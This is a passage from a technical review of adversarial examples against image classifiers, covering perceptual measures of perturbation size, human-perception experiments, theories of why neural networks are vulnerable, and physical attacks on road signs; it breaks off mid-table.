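|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, handwritten digits | 4.5% to 4.9% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 photographs | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For the digits, a member of the team edited each image by hand in a photo editor until both people and the network would misread it. The edits changed about 35 of the 784 pixels on average, enough to add or erase part of a stroke. People were confident in their wrong answers.

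The results for photographs are less damaging to current practice. The L∞ limit of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255, and the L2 limit of 6 is more than three times the largest L2 change possible under the usual limit. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that lower limits might make it impossible to mislead people. They also stress that earlier adversarial examples may well have been imperceptible, because an attack need not change an image as much as the limit allows.

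Some norms preserve labels better than others. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) compares pairs of real handwritten digits and finds a 3 and a 7 that differ in only 63 pixels. Under the L0, L1 and L2 norms (L1 is the sum of the absolute changes), some digits of different classes are closer together than a digit and a noisy copy of itself. Under L∞, the 3 and the 7 are 1.0 apart, the maximum. A small L∞ budget therefore rules out changes that would redraw the digit, which makes L∞ useful for reusing labels even though it is a poor measure of visibility.

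A norm also doesn't depend on where in the picture a change falls. In *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2018) altered ten pixels of a photograph by the same amount in two places. The changes were hard to find on a cluttered desk but stood out on a plain black bag, an effect vision researchers call contrast masking. Luo and colleagues replaced the norm with a weighted sum that divides the change to each pixel by the standard deviation of brightness in the surrounding 3-by-3 square. A change in a smooth area with a standard deviation of 0.01 then counts ten times as much as the same change in a busy area with a standard deviation of 0.1.

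### Replacing the norm with a perceptual distance

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of two images instead of single pixels. For matching windows x and x′, the usual formula is

SSIM = [(2μμ′ + c₁)(2σₓₓ′ + c₂)] / [(μ² + μ′² + c₁)(σ² + σ′² + c₂)]

where μ and μ′ are the average brightnesses, σ² and σ′² are the variances, σₓₓ′ is the covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for a whole image is the average over its windows. It is 1 for identical images and falls as the patterns in the windows diverge. If every pixel becomes one level brighter, only the terms for average brightness change, and the score hardly moves. Random noise of the same size disturbs the pattern and lowers the score more.

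SSIM also has problems. Sharif and colleagues found that it gave the slightly shifted horse a score of only 0.36. It gave 0.95 to two portraits with the faces of Judi Dench and Daniel Craig swapped, compared with 0.87 for a portrait and a noisy copy of it. An attacker could therefore change who is in the picture while keeping SSIM high, yet a slight camera movement would count as a large change.

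Other methods estimate how much each part of an image can change before a viewer notices. *Perception Improvement for Free* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2020) uses models of this just-noticeable difference that engineers had developed for image compression. These models permit larger changes where texture or brightness hides them. One version of the attack splits the image into 8-by-8 pixel blocks, as JPEG compression does, and alters the strength of coarse and fine patterns in each block according to how sensitive the eye is to them.

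Ten volunteers saw altered images beside the originals for two seconds and rated their quality from 1 to 5. A standard transfer attack with a uniform budget of 14 levels scored 2.15, close to the grade for "disturbing visual artifacts". The block-based version scored 3.58, and the average success rates of the two against six networks were about the same (49.5% for the standard attack and 50.5% for the block-based one). Ten raters is a small sample, but the gap in ratings was similar for the two other attacks that Wang and colleagues modified.

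LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, bases the comparison on a neural network. Zhang, Isola and colleagues introduced it in 2018. One feeds both images into a network trained to classify photographs and records the numbers that several of its layers produce. After rescaling, the distance is

LPIPS(x, x′) = sum over layers of the average over positions of ‖w · (a − a′)‖²

where a and a′ are the two sets of numbers at one position in a layer, and w is a set of weights. Zhang and colleagues chose the weights to match the answers of people who had seen an image patch with two distorted copies and picked the copy closer to the original. LPIPS agreed with people better than SSIM did.

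Replacing the norm with LPIPS also helped defenders. A norm-based defence usually protects against attacks under the norm it was built for and little else. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi trained networks on adversarial examples within an LPIPS limit, then tested them on five other kinds of attack, including small spatial distortions and changes of colour. When an attacker could use any of the five, the networks' accuracy was more than double that of the next best method, although the training had included none of these attacks.

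LPIPS is still not a reliable measure of what people see. It uses a neural network, so it has adversarial examples too. Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen showed in 2019 that an attacker can make its output strongly contradict human judgement. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) avoids this problem by asking people directly. Its method replaces the norm with human judgements in an evolutionary search that proposes altered images over several rounds. The method worked on traffic signs, but it needs a person's attention throughout, so it cannot replace a formula in tests on thousands of images.

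### What people notice

The most direct evidence on common budgets comes from Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*. They recruited 330 people online and showed each of them ten photographs of birds, 224 pixels square, in five versions, one unaltered and four with perturbations of up to 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants had to decide whether each of the 50 images had been perturbed.

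They recognised more than 80% of the perturbed images at 8/255 and most of those at 4/255, but almost none at 1/255. Yet perturbations of at most 1/255 reduced the accuracy of an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, at identifying species from 73.72% to 0.15%. For DenseNet-121, another common network, accuracy fell from 76.88% to 0.05%. An attack on a stored image file can therefore be indistinguishable to nearly everyone and almost certain to succeed.

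The detection rates probably overstate how often an unprepared person would notice a perturbation. Participants knew that some images were perturbed, and they had seen examples at 8/255 and 1/255 before they started. They also saw the same bird several times at different perturbation strengths, so they could compare them.

In *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2020, first released in 2019), Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues tested whether altered images were indistinguishable from the originals. They showed 35 people pairs of images side by side for five seconds and asked whether the two were identical. The altered images came from 80 photographs, and the attack continued until a network was 99% certain of the wrong label. People usually noticed the result of an ordinary iterated attack, which left patterns in smooth areas such as sky.

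Göpfert and colleagues also tested a version that changed only the areas with varied brightness. Participants called most of those pairs identical, but significantly less often than they did for pairs that really were identical. The paper's conclusion that people do not perceive these images as different from the originals is therefore too strong.

Duan, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, tested "imperceptible" in the sense of natural-looking. They showed 130 people images one at a time, without the originals, and asked whether each was "natural and realistic". Across 1,953 answers, people said yes 77.3% of the time for images with noise of up to 16/255 on the main object, and 19.0% of the time for images with an adversarial patch, a small region of unrestricted colours.

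The 16/255 noise was twice as strong as the noise that most of Redgrave and Czajka's participants recognised, yet most people accepted it. The images and the attacked regions differed between the studies, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the question participants were asked must explain part of the gap. People looking for noise find it, but people asked whether a photograph looks realistic may put it down to poor image quality. Duan and colleagues did not include unaltered photographs, so it is unclear how far 77.3% falls below the rate for those.

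Their own attack disguises large changes instead of keeping changes small. It minimises a loss whose terms make the altered region resemble the colours and textures of a reference picture, such as a rusty surface, while preserving the object's content and smoothing out abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. A final term rewards the wrong label. People accepted the resulting images 80.7% of the time, about as often as they accepted the noise. In one test with printed pictures and a phone camera, a classifier labelled a street sign with stain-like marks "barbershop".

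This approach matters for vehicles because cameras rarely capture faint noise well enough for it to work. When Duan and colleagues printed a noise pattern and photographed it, the smallest budget that got a tree trunk classified as a street sign was 128/255, half the full brightness range. Noise of that strength still failed on a sports jersey. An attacker who has to fool a system through its camera usually cannot use an indistinguishable pattern and must choose among visible ones.

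### Whether the perturbations also sway people

If a perturbation changed what people saw as well as the network's output, the assumption that the correct label stays the same would be in doubt. Elsayed and colleagues tested for this effect in 38 people. They computed each perturbation on ten networks at once, with a filter in front of each network to imitate how human vision blurs away from the centre of gaze. The perturbations were easy to see at the limit of 32/255, but people with unlimited time generally still gave the original label.

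In the experiment, an image appeared for only 63 or 71 milliseconds. Ten high-contrast random patterns followed, to interrupt further processing in the brain. The participant then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". In some trials neither answer was right, such as when the image showed an aeroplane with a perturbation that pushed networks towards "dog". In all three groups of images, people chose the targeted label significantly more often than half the time.

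Perturbations also reduced people's accuracy when the right answer was available. To check that noise alone was not the cause, Elsayed and colleagues added the same perturbation upside down. The flipped pattern contained just as much noise but no longer lined up with the image, and it changed the output of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. Most people made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up. Of the 35 who judged cats and dogs, for instance, 22 did worse with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one, and 29 did worse with it than on the original images.

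Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). Participants saw two altered copies of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like a named class, such as a cat, even if the photograph showed something else. More often than chance would predict, they chose the copy that the researchers had perturbed towards that class. A small bias remained even when no pixel value had changed by more than two levels out of 255.

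Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, reject the idea that people have adversarial examples in the sense that networks do. In their example, a ResNet-50 labels a photograph of bananas "baseball", "power drill" or "African crocodile" after changes of at most 1% of the brightness range. They conjecture that no change of that size could make a person see a crocodile. They argue that people rely heavily on shape, and that tiny changes cannot move an object's outline much.

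Wichmann and Geirhos object that Elsayed and colleagues showed the images so briefly that people were right only about 75% of the time even without a perturbation, when guessing would give 50%. People also had to choose between similar things, such as cabbage and broccoli. Wichmann and Geirhos say they would change their minds if people chose "crocodile" over "banana" after looking straight at the image for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds, with the same 1% limit.

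Neither experiment meets that test. Elsayed and colleagues used changes more than twelve times the limit. The smallest changes in the 2023 study were within the limit, but its participants only had to say which of two pictures seemed more cat-like, which they could do without mistaking a vase for a cat. The findings are compatible with Wichmann and Geirhos's conjecture, because a pattern can influence a close choice without overriding an obvious answer. Someone approaching a stop sign can look at it for several seconds, far longer than the participants who made errors had, and will still see a stop sign. Experimenters can therefore keep treating the original label as correct at the usual perturbation limits.

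### Whether an attacker needs to go unnoticed

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues challenged the emphasis on tiny perturbations in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They examined the security scenarios that researchers had used to justify their papers and asked what would constrain a real attacker in each. They found no convincing case in which the altered input had to be indistinguishable from a particular original. A spammer needs a message that people can still read, and someone trying to get past a guarded camera must avoid looking suspicious. In both cases the attacker can choose the starting input, and nobody has an original to compare the result with.

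The stop sign is one of their main examples. An attacker who wants a car to miss the sign can cover it or knock it over, without knowing anything about neural networks. Signs also go missing by accident, so a car that depends on seeing every one of them is already unsafe. Attackers have even less need to hide their changes if the car has no driver to notice a strange sticker. For this reason, some researchers who test driving networks in simulators don't require the changes to be invisible.

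However, a class-preserving adversarial sticker has one advantage for an attacker over a missing sign, because it misleads only machines. Human drivers still see a stop sign and stop, so traffic looks normal and nobody has much reason to complain to the road authority. A missing sign affects everyone at the junction and is likely to be replaced.

In a supervised system such as Tesla's, a driver who knows where the car should stop can see that it is not slowing down and intervene, even if the perturbation is invisible. An invisible perturbation only avoids the early warning that an odd-looking sign might give. That warning could matter, because at 50 km/h a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react after seeing that something is wrong travels about 21 metres in that time. Stains or ordinary graffiti would be unlikely to give such a warning.

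Even when every target is driverless, the attacker has a reason to avoid suspicion, because road crews may remove a pattern they notice. If 200 vulnerable cars pass a sign each day and the attack causes a dangerous error on one pass in 1,000, an obvious pattern that is removed after one day causes 0.2 expected errors. A pattern that resembles weathering and stays for 100 days causes 20. An attacker waiting for one particular car can ignore this, since the pattern needs to last only until that car arrives.

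An unnoticed perturbation can also help the attacker after a crash. Redgrave and Czajka argue that people can recover and learn from a mistake they can explain, and that even untrained operators can usually identify the cause of a failure when the perturbation is 8/255. A pattern that looks like rust could lead investigators to blame the weather or the network, and the manufacturer might then retrain on pictures of rusty signs while the attacker moves to another junction. An attacker who uses infrared light can take the lamp away and leave no trace on the sign, but the car may have recorded what its camera saw.

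## Why neural networks have adversarial examples

Any explanation of adversarial examples has to account for three facts. Ordinarily trained networks have adversarial examples close to almost every image. An example computed on one network often misleads another. After more than ten years of work on defences, even the best-defended networks have many. Salvatore and colleagues reviewed the main theories in March 2026 and found no consensus on the cause. The cause matters for vehicles because it affects how long the first premise will hold. Better training may remove adversarial examples if they result from how engineers train networks, but not if every accurate classifier of large images must have them.

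### Near-linear behaviour

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks have adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear models. Engineers build networks from parts that behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train, so many tiny pixel changes add up in a deep network much as they do in a linear classifier. Researchers had first guessed that the cause was the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

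"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tests whether a network responds nearly linearly to its input by moving a digit image steadily further in the direction given by the fast gradient sign method and recording the network's raw scores. The scores changed along nearly straight lines, and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of step sizes. Adversarial examples therefore fill broad regions of the input space rather than scattered pockets. A perturbation only has to point in roughly the right direction, which makes it more likely to work on a second network.

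Goodfellow and colleagues also tested why different networks often assign the same wrong label to an adversarial example. They computed adversarial examples on a deep network and gave them to two simpler models, a linear classifier and an RBF network, which responds strongly only to inputs near a stored pattern. When the deep network and the linear classifier were both wrong, their labels matched 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and the RBF network, the figure was 54.3%. This fits the researchers' suggestion that deep networks learn something close to a linear classifier trained on the same data.

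The RBF network may also show why the problem is hard to remove. It misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. But such networks generalise poorly, and the deeper versions that Goodfellow and colleagues tried were difficult to train. Averaging the outputs of twelve ordinary networks didn't help much either, since an attack on all twelve together still caused errors on 91.1% of digits.

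Deep networks, however, are less linear than this account suggests. If they were that linear, one large step along the gradient would be nearly the best possible attack, but Carlini and Wagner found that repeated small steps succeed far more often. Linearity also doesn't explain why the weights are sensitive to changes that people ignore. In their 2016 paper on boundary tilting, Tanay and Griffin attributed this sensitivity to the boundary between two classes, which can tilt along directions in which the training images hardly vary. This tilt barely reduces accuracy, but it brings the boundary close to the images.

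### High-dimensional geometry

Other theories attribute adversarial examples to how many numbers make up each input. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a task where the correct answer is known for every input. Each input is a list of 500 numbers, treated as a point in 500-dimensional space. The two classes are concentric spheres centered on the origin, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3.

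A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million random test points. Yet an attack that stayed on the inner sphere, where every point has the same correct class, found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The reason is that "most of a sphere" looks different in 500 dimensions. Pick any pole, and nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator, because a random point's coordinate along any one axis is typically only about 1/√n in size, where n is the number of dimensions. Suppose a network gets 1% of the sphere wrong. The arrangement that keeps those errors furthest from everything else is a cap around one pole, and even that cap reaches down to a height of 0.10. The average distance from a random point to the nearest error is therefore at most about

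d ≈ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where μ is the error rate and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. An error rate of 1% gives 0.10, and an error rate of one in a million gives 0.21. Cutting the errors ten-thousandfold only doubles the distance. Networks of three different designs came close to this limit, which suggests that their architecture was not to blame.

On the spheres, adversarial examples exist because the network makes some errors, and they are hard to remove because those errors must become extremely rare. But adversarial examples can be avoided. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network suited to the task on unlimited data, and it reached a perfect solution. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that uses a modest amount of data and classifies nearly every point on the spheres correctly, even under attack.

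Networks have more room to become robust on real images than on the spheres. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the data and lay an average L2 distance of 6.59 from a digit. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. Geometry alone therefore doesn't prevent a network with a similar error rate from being about five times as robust.

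Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, went further and proved a result for any classifier, including one that makes no errors. Consider images whose n pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible images. A random image from that class is either misclassified already or within an L2 distance ε of a different label with probability at least

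1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

A later paper corrects an error in the exponent of the published statement. U measures how concentrated the class is. It equals 1 if the class's images are spread evenly over all possible images, as pure noise would be. In that case, ε = 1 guarantees a label change for 99.3% of images. On a CIFAR-10 photograph, a change of this size averages fewer than five brightness levels.

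But photographs are not spread evenly. If a class contains only images whose pixel values all lie within half of the brightness range, U is 2 to the power of 3,072, and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 26. That is more than the typical distance between two completely random images, which is 22.6. Also, if a classifier is perfect, any image that crosses its boundary has really changed class, so it isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense.

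Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the variety of the images affects robustness more than the number of pixels does. They proved that enlarging images of digits by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels does not make the task fundamentally less robust, even though it adds dimensions. They also found that classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 values each, were far easier to attack than classifiers of enlarged digits, which have 3,136.

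In the most systematic test so far, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (June 2026), Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues shrank photographs of seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures to four sizes between 64 and 400 pixels a side. They trained 192 networks, some with defences, and measured the mean squared change per pixel value that an attack needed to succeed on 90% of images. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the change needed to fool the most robust network at each size fell by a factor of about 6 on food and more than 20 on the generated pictures. On food, that corresponds to a typical change of about 4.5 brightness levels at 64 pixels and 1.9 at 400.

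More pixels do make attacks easier, but the theorems don't explain why. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume that each class occupies and found that it shrinks at least exponentially as resolution rises. When they put their measured values into the formula, the guaranteed probability fell below zero, so the formula guarantees nothing. They leave open whether the trend comes from geometry and the data or from the design of the networks.

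One of the models tested resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels and passes it to a fixed image encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. Only a small classifier on top was retrained. The change needed to fool the model on seed pictures still fell tenfold as the original picture grew. Since the encoder was the same each time, having more pixels to change probably helps the attacker in itself.

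### Ordinary errors in noise

Neural networks misclassify some images with strong random noise, and these errors may be enough to imply that adversarial examples exist. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues developed this idea in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019). Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of a photograph's 150,528 values typically moves it an L2 distance of 38.8 from the original. Along any single direction, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1. If the network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies and its decision boundary is roughly flat, the boundary is only 0.23 from the original, so an attacker who knows the direction to the boundary needs a change about 170 times smaller than the noise.

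Errors in noise are common enough to matter. Ford and colleagues estimated how often noise would cause an error on each CIFAR-10 test image, using networks already trained on noisy images. They found many errors on noisy versions of most test images, not just a few difficult ones.

The same arithmetic shows why adding noise during training is a weak defence. Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million moves a flat boundary only from 0.23 to 0.48. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit classifiers on random noise, the fast gradient sign method still caused errors on 86% to 90% of images. But the argument only traces adversarial examples to errors in noise. It doesn't explain why networks make those errors or imply that two networks will make the same ones.

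Adversarial examples may differ from a network's ordinary mistakes. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, trained networks on a controlled visual task with almost unlimited data. The remaining test errors were mostly near the true boundary between classes, on images that are also harder for people. Adversarial errors appeared almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When the attack could use only images that the task itself might produce, 90% of these errors disappeared. Training with random noise had a similar effect, though it did not in Goodfellow and colleagues' test.

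This supports the view that most adversarial examples lie off the data, where training has never corrected the network. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) stress that if the images of a class vary in only a few dimensions, an attacker can move off them in thousands of other directions. They also prove that training on perturbed copies of each image covers this space inefficiently. But the errors on the concentric spheres lay on the data, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

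### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that adversarial examples arise because networks respond to real patterns in the data. A feature here is any number computed from an image. It is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if a small perturbation can destroy or reverse that correlation. For example, a texture too faint for people to see might be more common in photographs of cats than of dogs. Training rewards only correct labels, so a network would use the texture, and an attacker could then add it to a photograph of a dog to make the network label it a cat.

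Their best-known experiment tests whether perturbations contain such patterns:

1. Take a training photograph, such as one of a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Perturb the photograph slightly until an ordinary network outputs "cat". A person still sees a dog.
3. Label the altered photograph "cat", and do the same for the rest of the training set.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, then test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

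To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled throughout, but the new network still classified the unaltered test photographs far better than chance. The perturbations must therefore have contained information about real cats.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes two versions of the experiment. In one, the new label was random, so the visible object did not predict it. In the other, every image of a class received the same new label, so all dogs might be labeled "cat". The second version is the harder test, because a network that learned to associate visible dogs with "cat" would misclassify real dogs unless the faint patterns outweighed the visible ones. In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that kept only robust features. Ordinary training on this set produced a network with some resistance to attack.

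This theory explains most directly why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Two networks trained on similar photographs learn the same useful patterns, and one perturbation changes those patterns for both. The theory also explains why the problem persists. A network that stops using fragile patterns loses information that helps it label ordinary images.

Later papers disputed how much the experiment proves. It shows that some perturbations contain predictive patterns, but not that all of them do. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls those without such patterns "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are generally useful, because it concludes that networks can't learn good representations from them by other training methods.

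*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many fragile features may respond to small details that people also use to recognise things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a defence cannot filter out the fragile features without losing meaningful ones.

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) raises a different difficulty. It proves that small perturbations can change the output of image networks with random weights, which have learned no patterns from data. This doesn't refute Ilyas and colleagues, because the outputs of such networks are meaningless to begin with, but it shows that sensitivity to small changes can come from the architecture alone.

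### Superposition

Networks often have to represent more things than they have internal dimensions. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, chooses among 1,000 classes based on 512 numbers. It cannot give each class a direction at right angles to all the others, so some directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) argues that attacks exploit the overlaps.

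Suppose a network must report which of four inputs is largest but has only two internal dimensions. It can store the first and third inputs as opposite directions on one axis, and the second and fourth as opposite directions on the other. Its score for the first input is then x₁ − x₃, and its score for the second is x₂ − x₄. This works well if most inputs are usually zero.

With inputs of 0.6, 0.5, 0 and 0, the network scores class 1 at 0.6 and class 2 at 0.5, so it correctly outputs "class 1". Raising the third input to 0.2 lowers the score for class 1 to 0.4, and the network outputs "class 2" even though the first input is still the largest. In a network with four internal dimensions, the third input would not have affected the first score.

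Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on a larger version of this task. Because the correct answer follows from a simple rule, they could recompute it after each attack and count only real errors. For this linear network, the most effective L2 perturbation from class j to class k has a formula:

δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_k − w_j)

where W is the matrix that maps inputs to the internal dimensions, and w_j and w_k are the directions from which the network reads the two scores. The perturbations that projected gradient descent found were nearly parallel to this prediction. Their cosine similarity was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical directions, and random directions scored about zero.

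The controls are more persuasive. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples at any budget tested. With the number of dimensions fixed, robust accuracy fell steadily as the number of classes grew. The uncompressed network was also linear, so linearity without overlap was harmless in this task.

The experiment also changed how often attacks transferred between networks by changing the correlations between inputs. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random starting weights arranged their directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. A stronger pattern of correlations across all the classes forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

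It is less certain how far this extends to real images. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer before the final classification. For each successful attack, they took the classes other than the original and new labels and compared the change in each class's score with the change predicted from the overlaps in the last layer. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional network was also a poor classifier, with 58.7% accuracy on unaltered images compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional network.

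The effect can appear without an inserted narrow layer. Strengthening weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small during training, reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. When weight decay was weak, attacks still succeeded, but overlaps in the last layer explained little about them. Overlaps in earlier layers may explain more, but the paper has only preliminary results on this. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

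### Regions with too many dimensions

Salvatore and colleagues ask how much of the space of possible images a network classifies as a cat. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% probability. They sample this set by adjusting random noise, as described earlier, and estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy.

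Their main measure is the participation ratio:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance of the samples along one principal direction. If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 3. If the three variances are 10, 1 and 1, it is 1.4, because one direction dominates.

| Images | Dimensions available | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
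| Real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | About 10 |
| Images a standard CIFAR-10 network accepts | 3,072 | About 3,060 |
| Images the most robust CIFAR-10 networks accept | 3,072 | About 250 |
| Real ImageNet photographs of one class | 150,528 | About 20 |
| Images a standard ResNet-50 accepts | 150,528 | More than 130,000 |

A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gives about 20 dimensions for real CIFAR-10 photographs and at least 500 for the standard network. CLIP shows the same excess. The images it matched closely to "a photo of a bedroom" filled more than 135,000 dimensions, as did those it matched to a string of random letters.

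The proposed explanation of adversarial examples is that a region with so many dimensions passes close to every image. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which the region is an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, with d dimensions in a space of D. The expected squared distance from a random image to it is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the ellipsoid's average radius (the root mean square). The first term covers the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. In each of them, a random image and a randomly placed centre differ by 1/6 on average after squaring, and nothing can reduce that gap. The second term is what remains in the other directions if the image lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge. In simulations with D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all of them.

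The model predicts the right trend, but its distances are too large to match real attacks. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, roughly four times the largest L2 change possible under the usual budget. The model also predicts little further gain for today's most robust networks. Reducing d from 250 to 20 raises the squared distance only from about 470 to 509, so the model does not explain why these networks still fail on many images.

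The evidence from real networks is correlational. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the regions of images that a network accepted tended to have fewer dimensions and lie further from random starting points when the network had higher robust accuracy. No network had been trained to reduce the number of dimensions. In the most robust networks, samples from the regions with the fewest dimensions sometimes looked like recognisable horses, dogs or deer, whereas samples from other regions looked like noise.

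A correlation cannot show that fewer dimensions cause robustness. Training against attacks may make a network robust and lower the dimension only as a side effect. Part of the pattern could also come from the measurement. Robust networks usually give only 60% to 70% probability to photographs they classify correctly, while standard networks often give 95% or more. A threshold of 90% therefore selects unusually extreme images for a robust network and ordinary ones for a standard network.

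Distance and dimension are not fully independent. If a standard network needs only a tiny change to classify any noise image as a cat, the collected samples are still almost the original noise. Noise varies in every dimension, so the high dimension adds no information beyond the fact that the region is close by. Salvatore and colleagues say little about transfer, though two regions that both fill nearly all of the space would overlap a great deal.

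An intervention would be better evidence than a correlation. Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) tried a related intervention in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*. They trained each layer of a small network separately, with a loss that sets the ratio of distances between classes to distances within them. The network resisted attacks better than one with ordinary training, although it was not trained on any adversarial examples. However, the main tests used only random noise and the single-step fast gradient sign method, on digits and small greyscale photographs, so they may overstate the network's robustness. The intervention also changed the geometry of the hidden layers, not the set of images that the network accepts.

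### Which explanations can hold together

Most of these accounts describe different parts of one process. Near-linear behaviour explains how small changes add up once a network is sensitive to the wrong directions. Fragile features and superposition are two possible reasons for that sensitivity, and both can operate in the same network. A large accepted region could result from either. The argument from noise is compatible with all these explanations because it only links one kind of error to another.

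The claim that every classifier must have adversarial examples is harder to reconcile with the other explanations. Its theorems assume that images are spread out far more evenly than they are, and people classify photographs well without being misled by changes of this size. Experiments do show that higher resolution makes attacks easier, but not that it makes them unavoidable.

The main open question is whether adversarial examples come mostly from fragile features in the data or from superposition, which results from the network's limited internal space. Computer-generated images could settle it because the experimenter decides which patterns predict the label, whereas nobody knows all the faint patterns in photographs. The experimenter would make two training sets, one with faint predictive patterns and one without, and train both narrow and wide networks on each. If fragile features are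 the main cause, adversarial examples should largely disappear when the faint patterns are removed, whatever the network's width. If superposition is the main cause, they should disappear in the wide networks, whatever the data, unless training compresses those networks anyway.

If adversarial examples survive in a wide network trained without faint patterns, the remaining possible causes are the shape of the accepted regions and the lack of training on inputs away from the data. The next test would be to penalise the number of dimensions of these regions directly, without training on any adversarial examples, and then attack the network with a strong ensemble such as AutoAttack. If robust accuracy stayed near zero while the number of dimensions fell, high dimension would be a symptom of the vulnerability and not its cause.

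## Perturbations that work through a real sensor

The third premise is that an attacker can deliver the perturbation through a real sensor. An attacker can set every pixel value in a stored file exactly, but can attack a car only by altering the scene around it. The printer, the lens and the camera's software all change the pattern before it reaches the network.

### What a pattern loses on the way

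Printers reproduce colours inaccurately, so a difference of a few brightness levels may come out wrong or disappear. Sun and shadow change the brightness of the whole surface. The lens blurs neighbouring points together, the sensor adds noise, and compression discards fine detail. Viewing the surface at an angle skews the pattern, so its details no longer fall on the pixels the attacker computed them for.

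Fine detail in a perturbation fades with distance because each camera pixel averages over a larger area of the object. A camera that spreads 1,920 pixels over a 60-degree view has 32 pixels per degree, so a stop sign 76 centimetres wide is about 139 pixels across at 10 metres and 28 at 50 metres. If the attacker computed the perturbation on an image of the sign 224 pixels wide, each camera pixel at 50 metres averages an 8-by-8 block of that image. If the 64 changes in a block are positive or negative at random, their average is typically an eighth of the size of each one, so a perturbation of eight brightness levels shrinks to one.

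In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) measured how much of a perturbation's effect survives under mild conditions. They printed altered ImageNet photographs on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone held roughly straight in front of them, and cropped the pictures automatically. They attacked Inception v3 with full access to its weights and used 102 randomly chosen images in each test. The table gives the results for a perturbation budget of 16/255.

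| Attack | Correct on the files | Correct on photos of the prints | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
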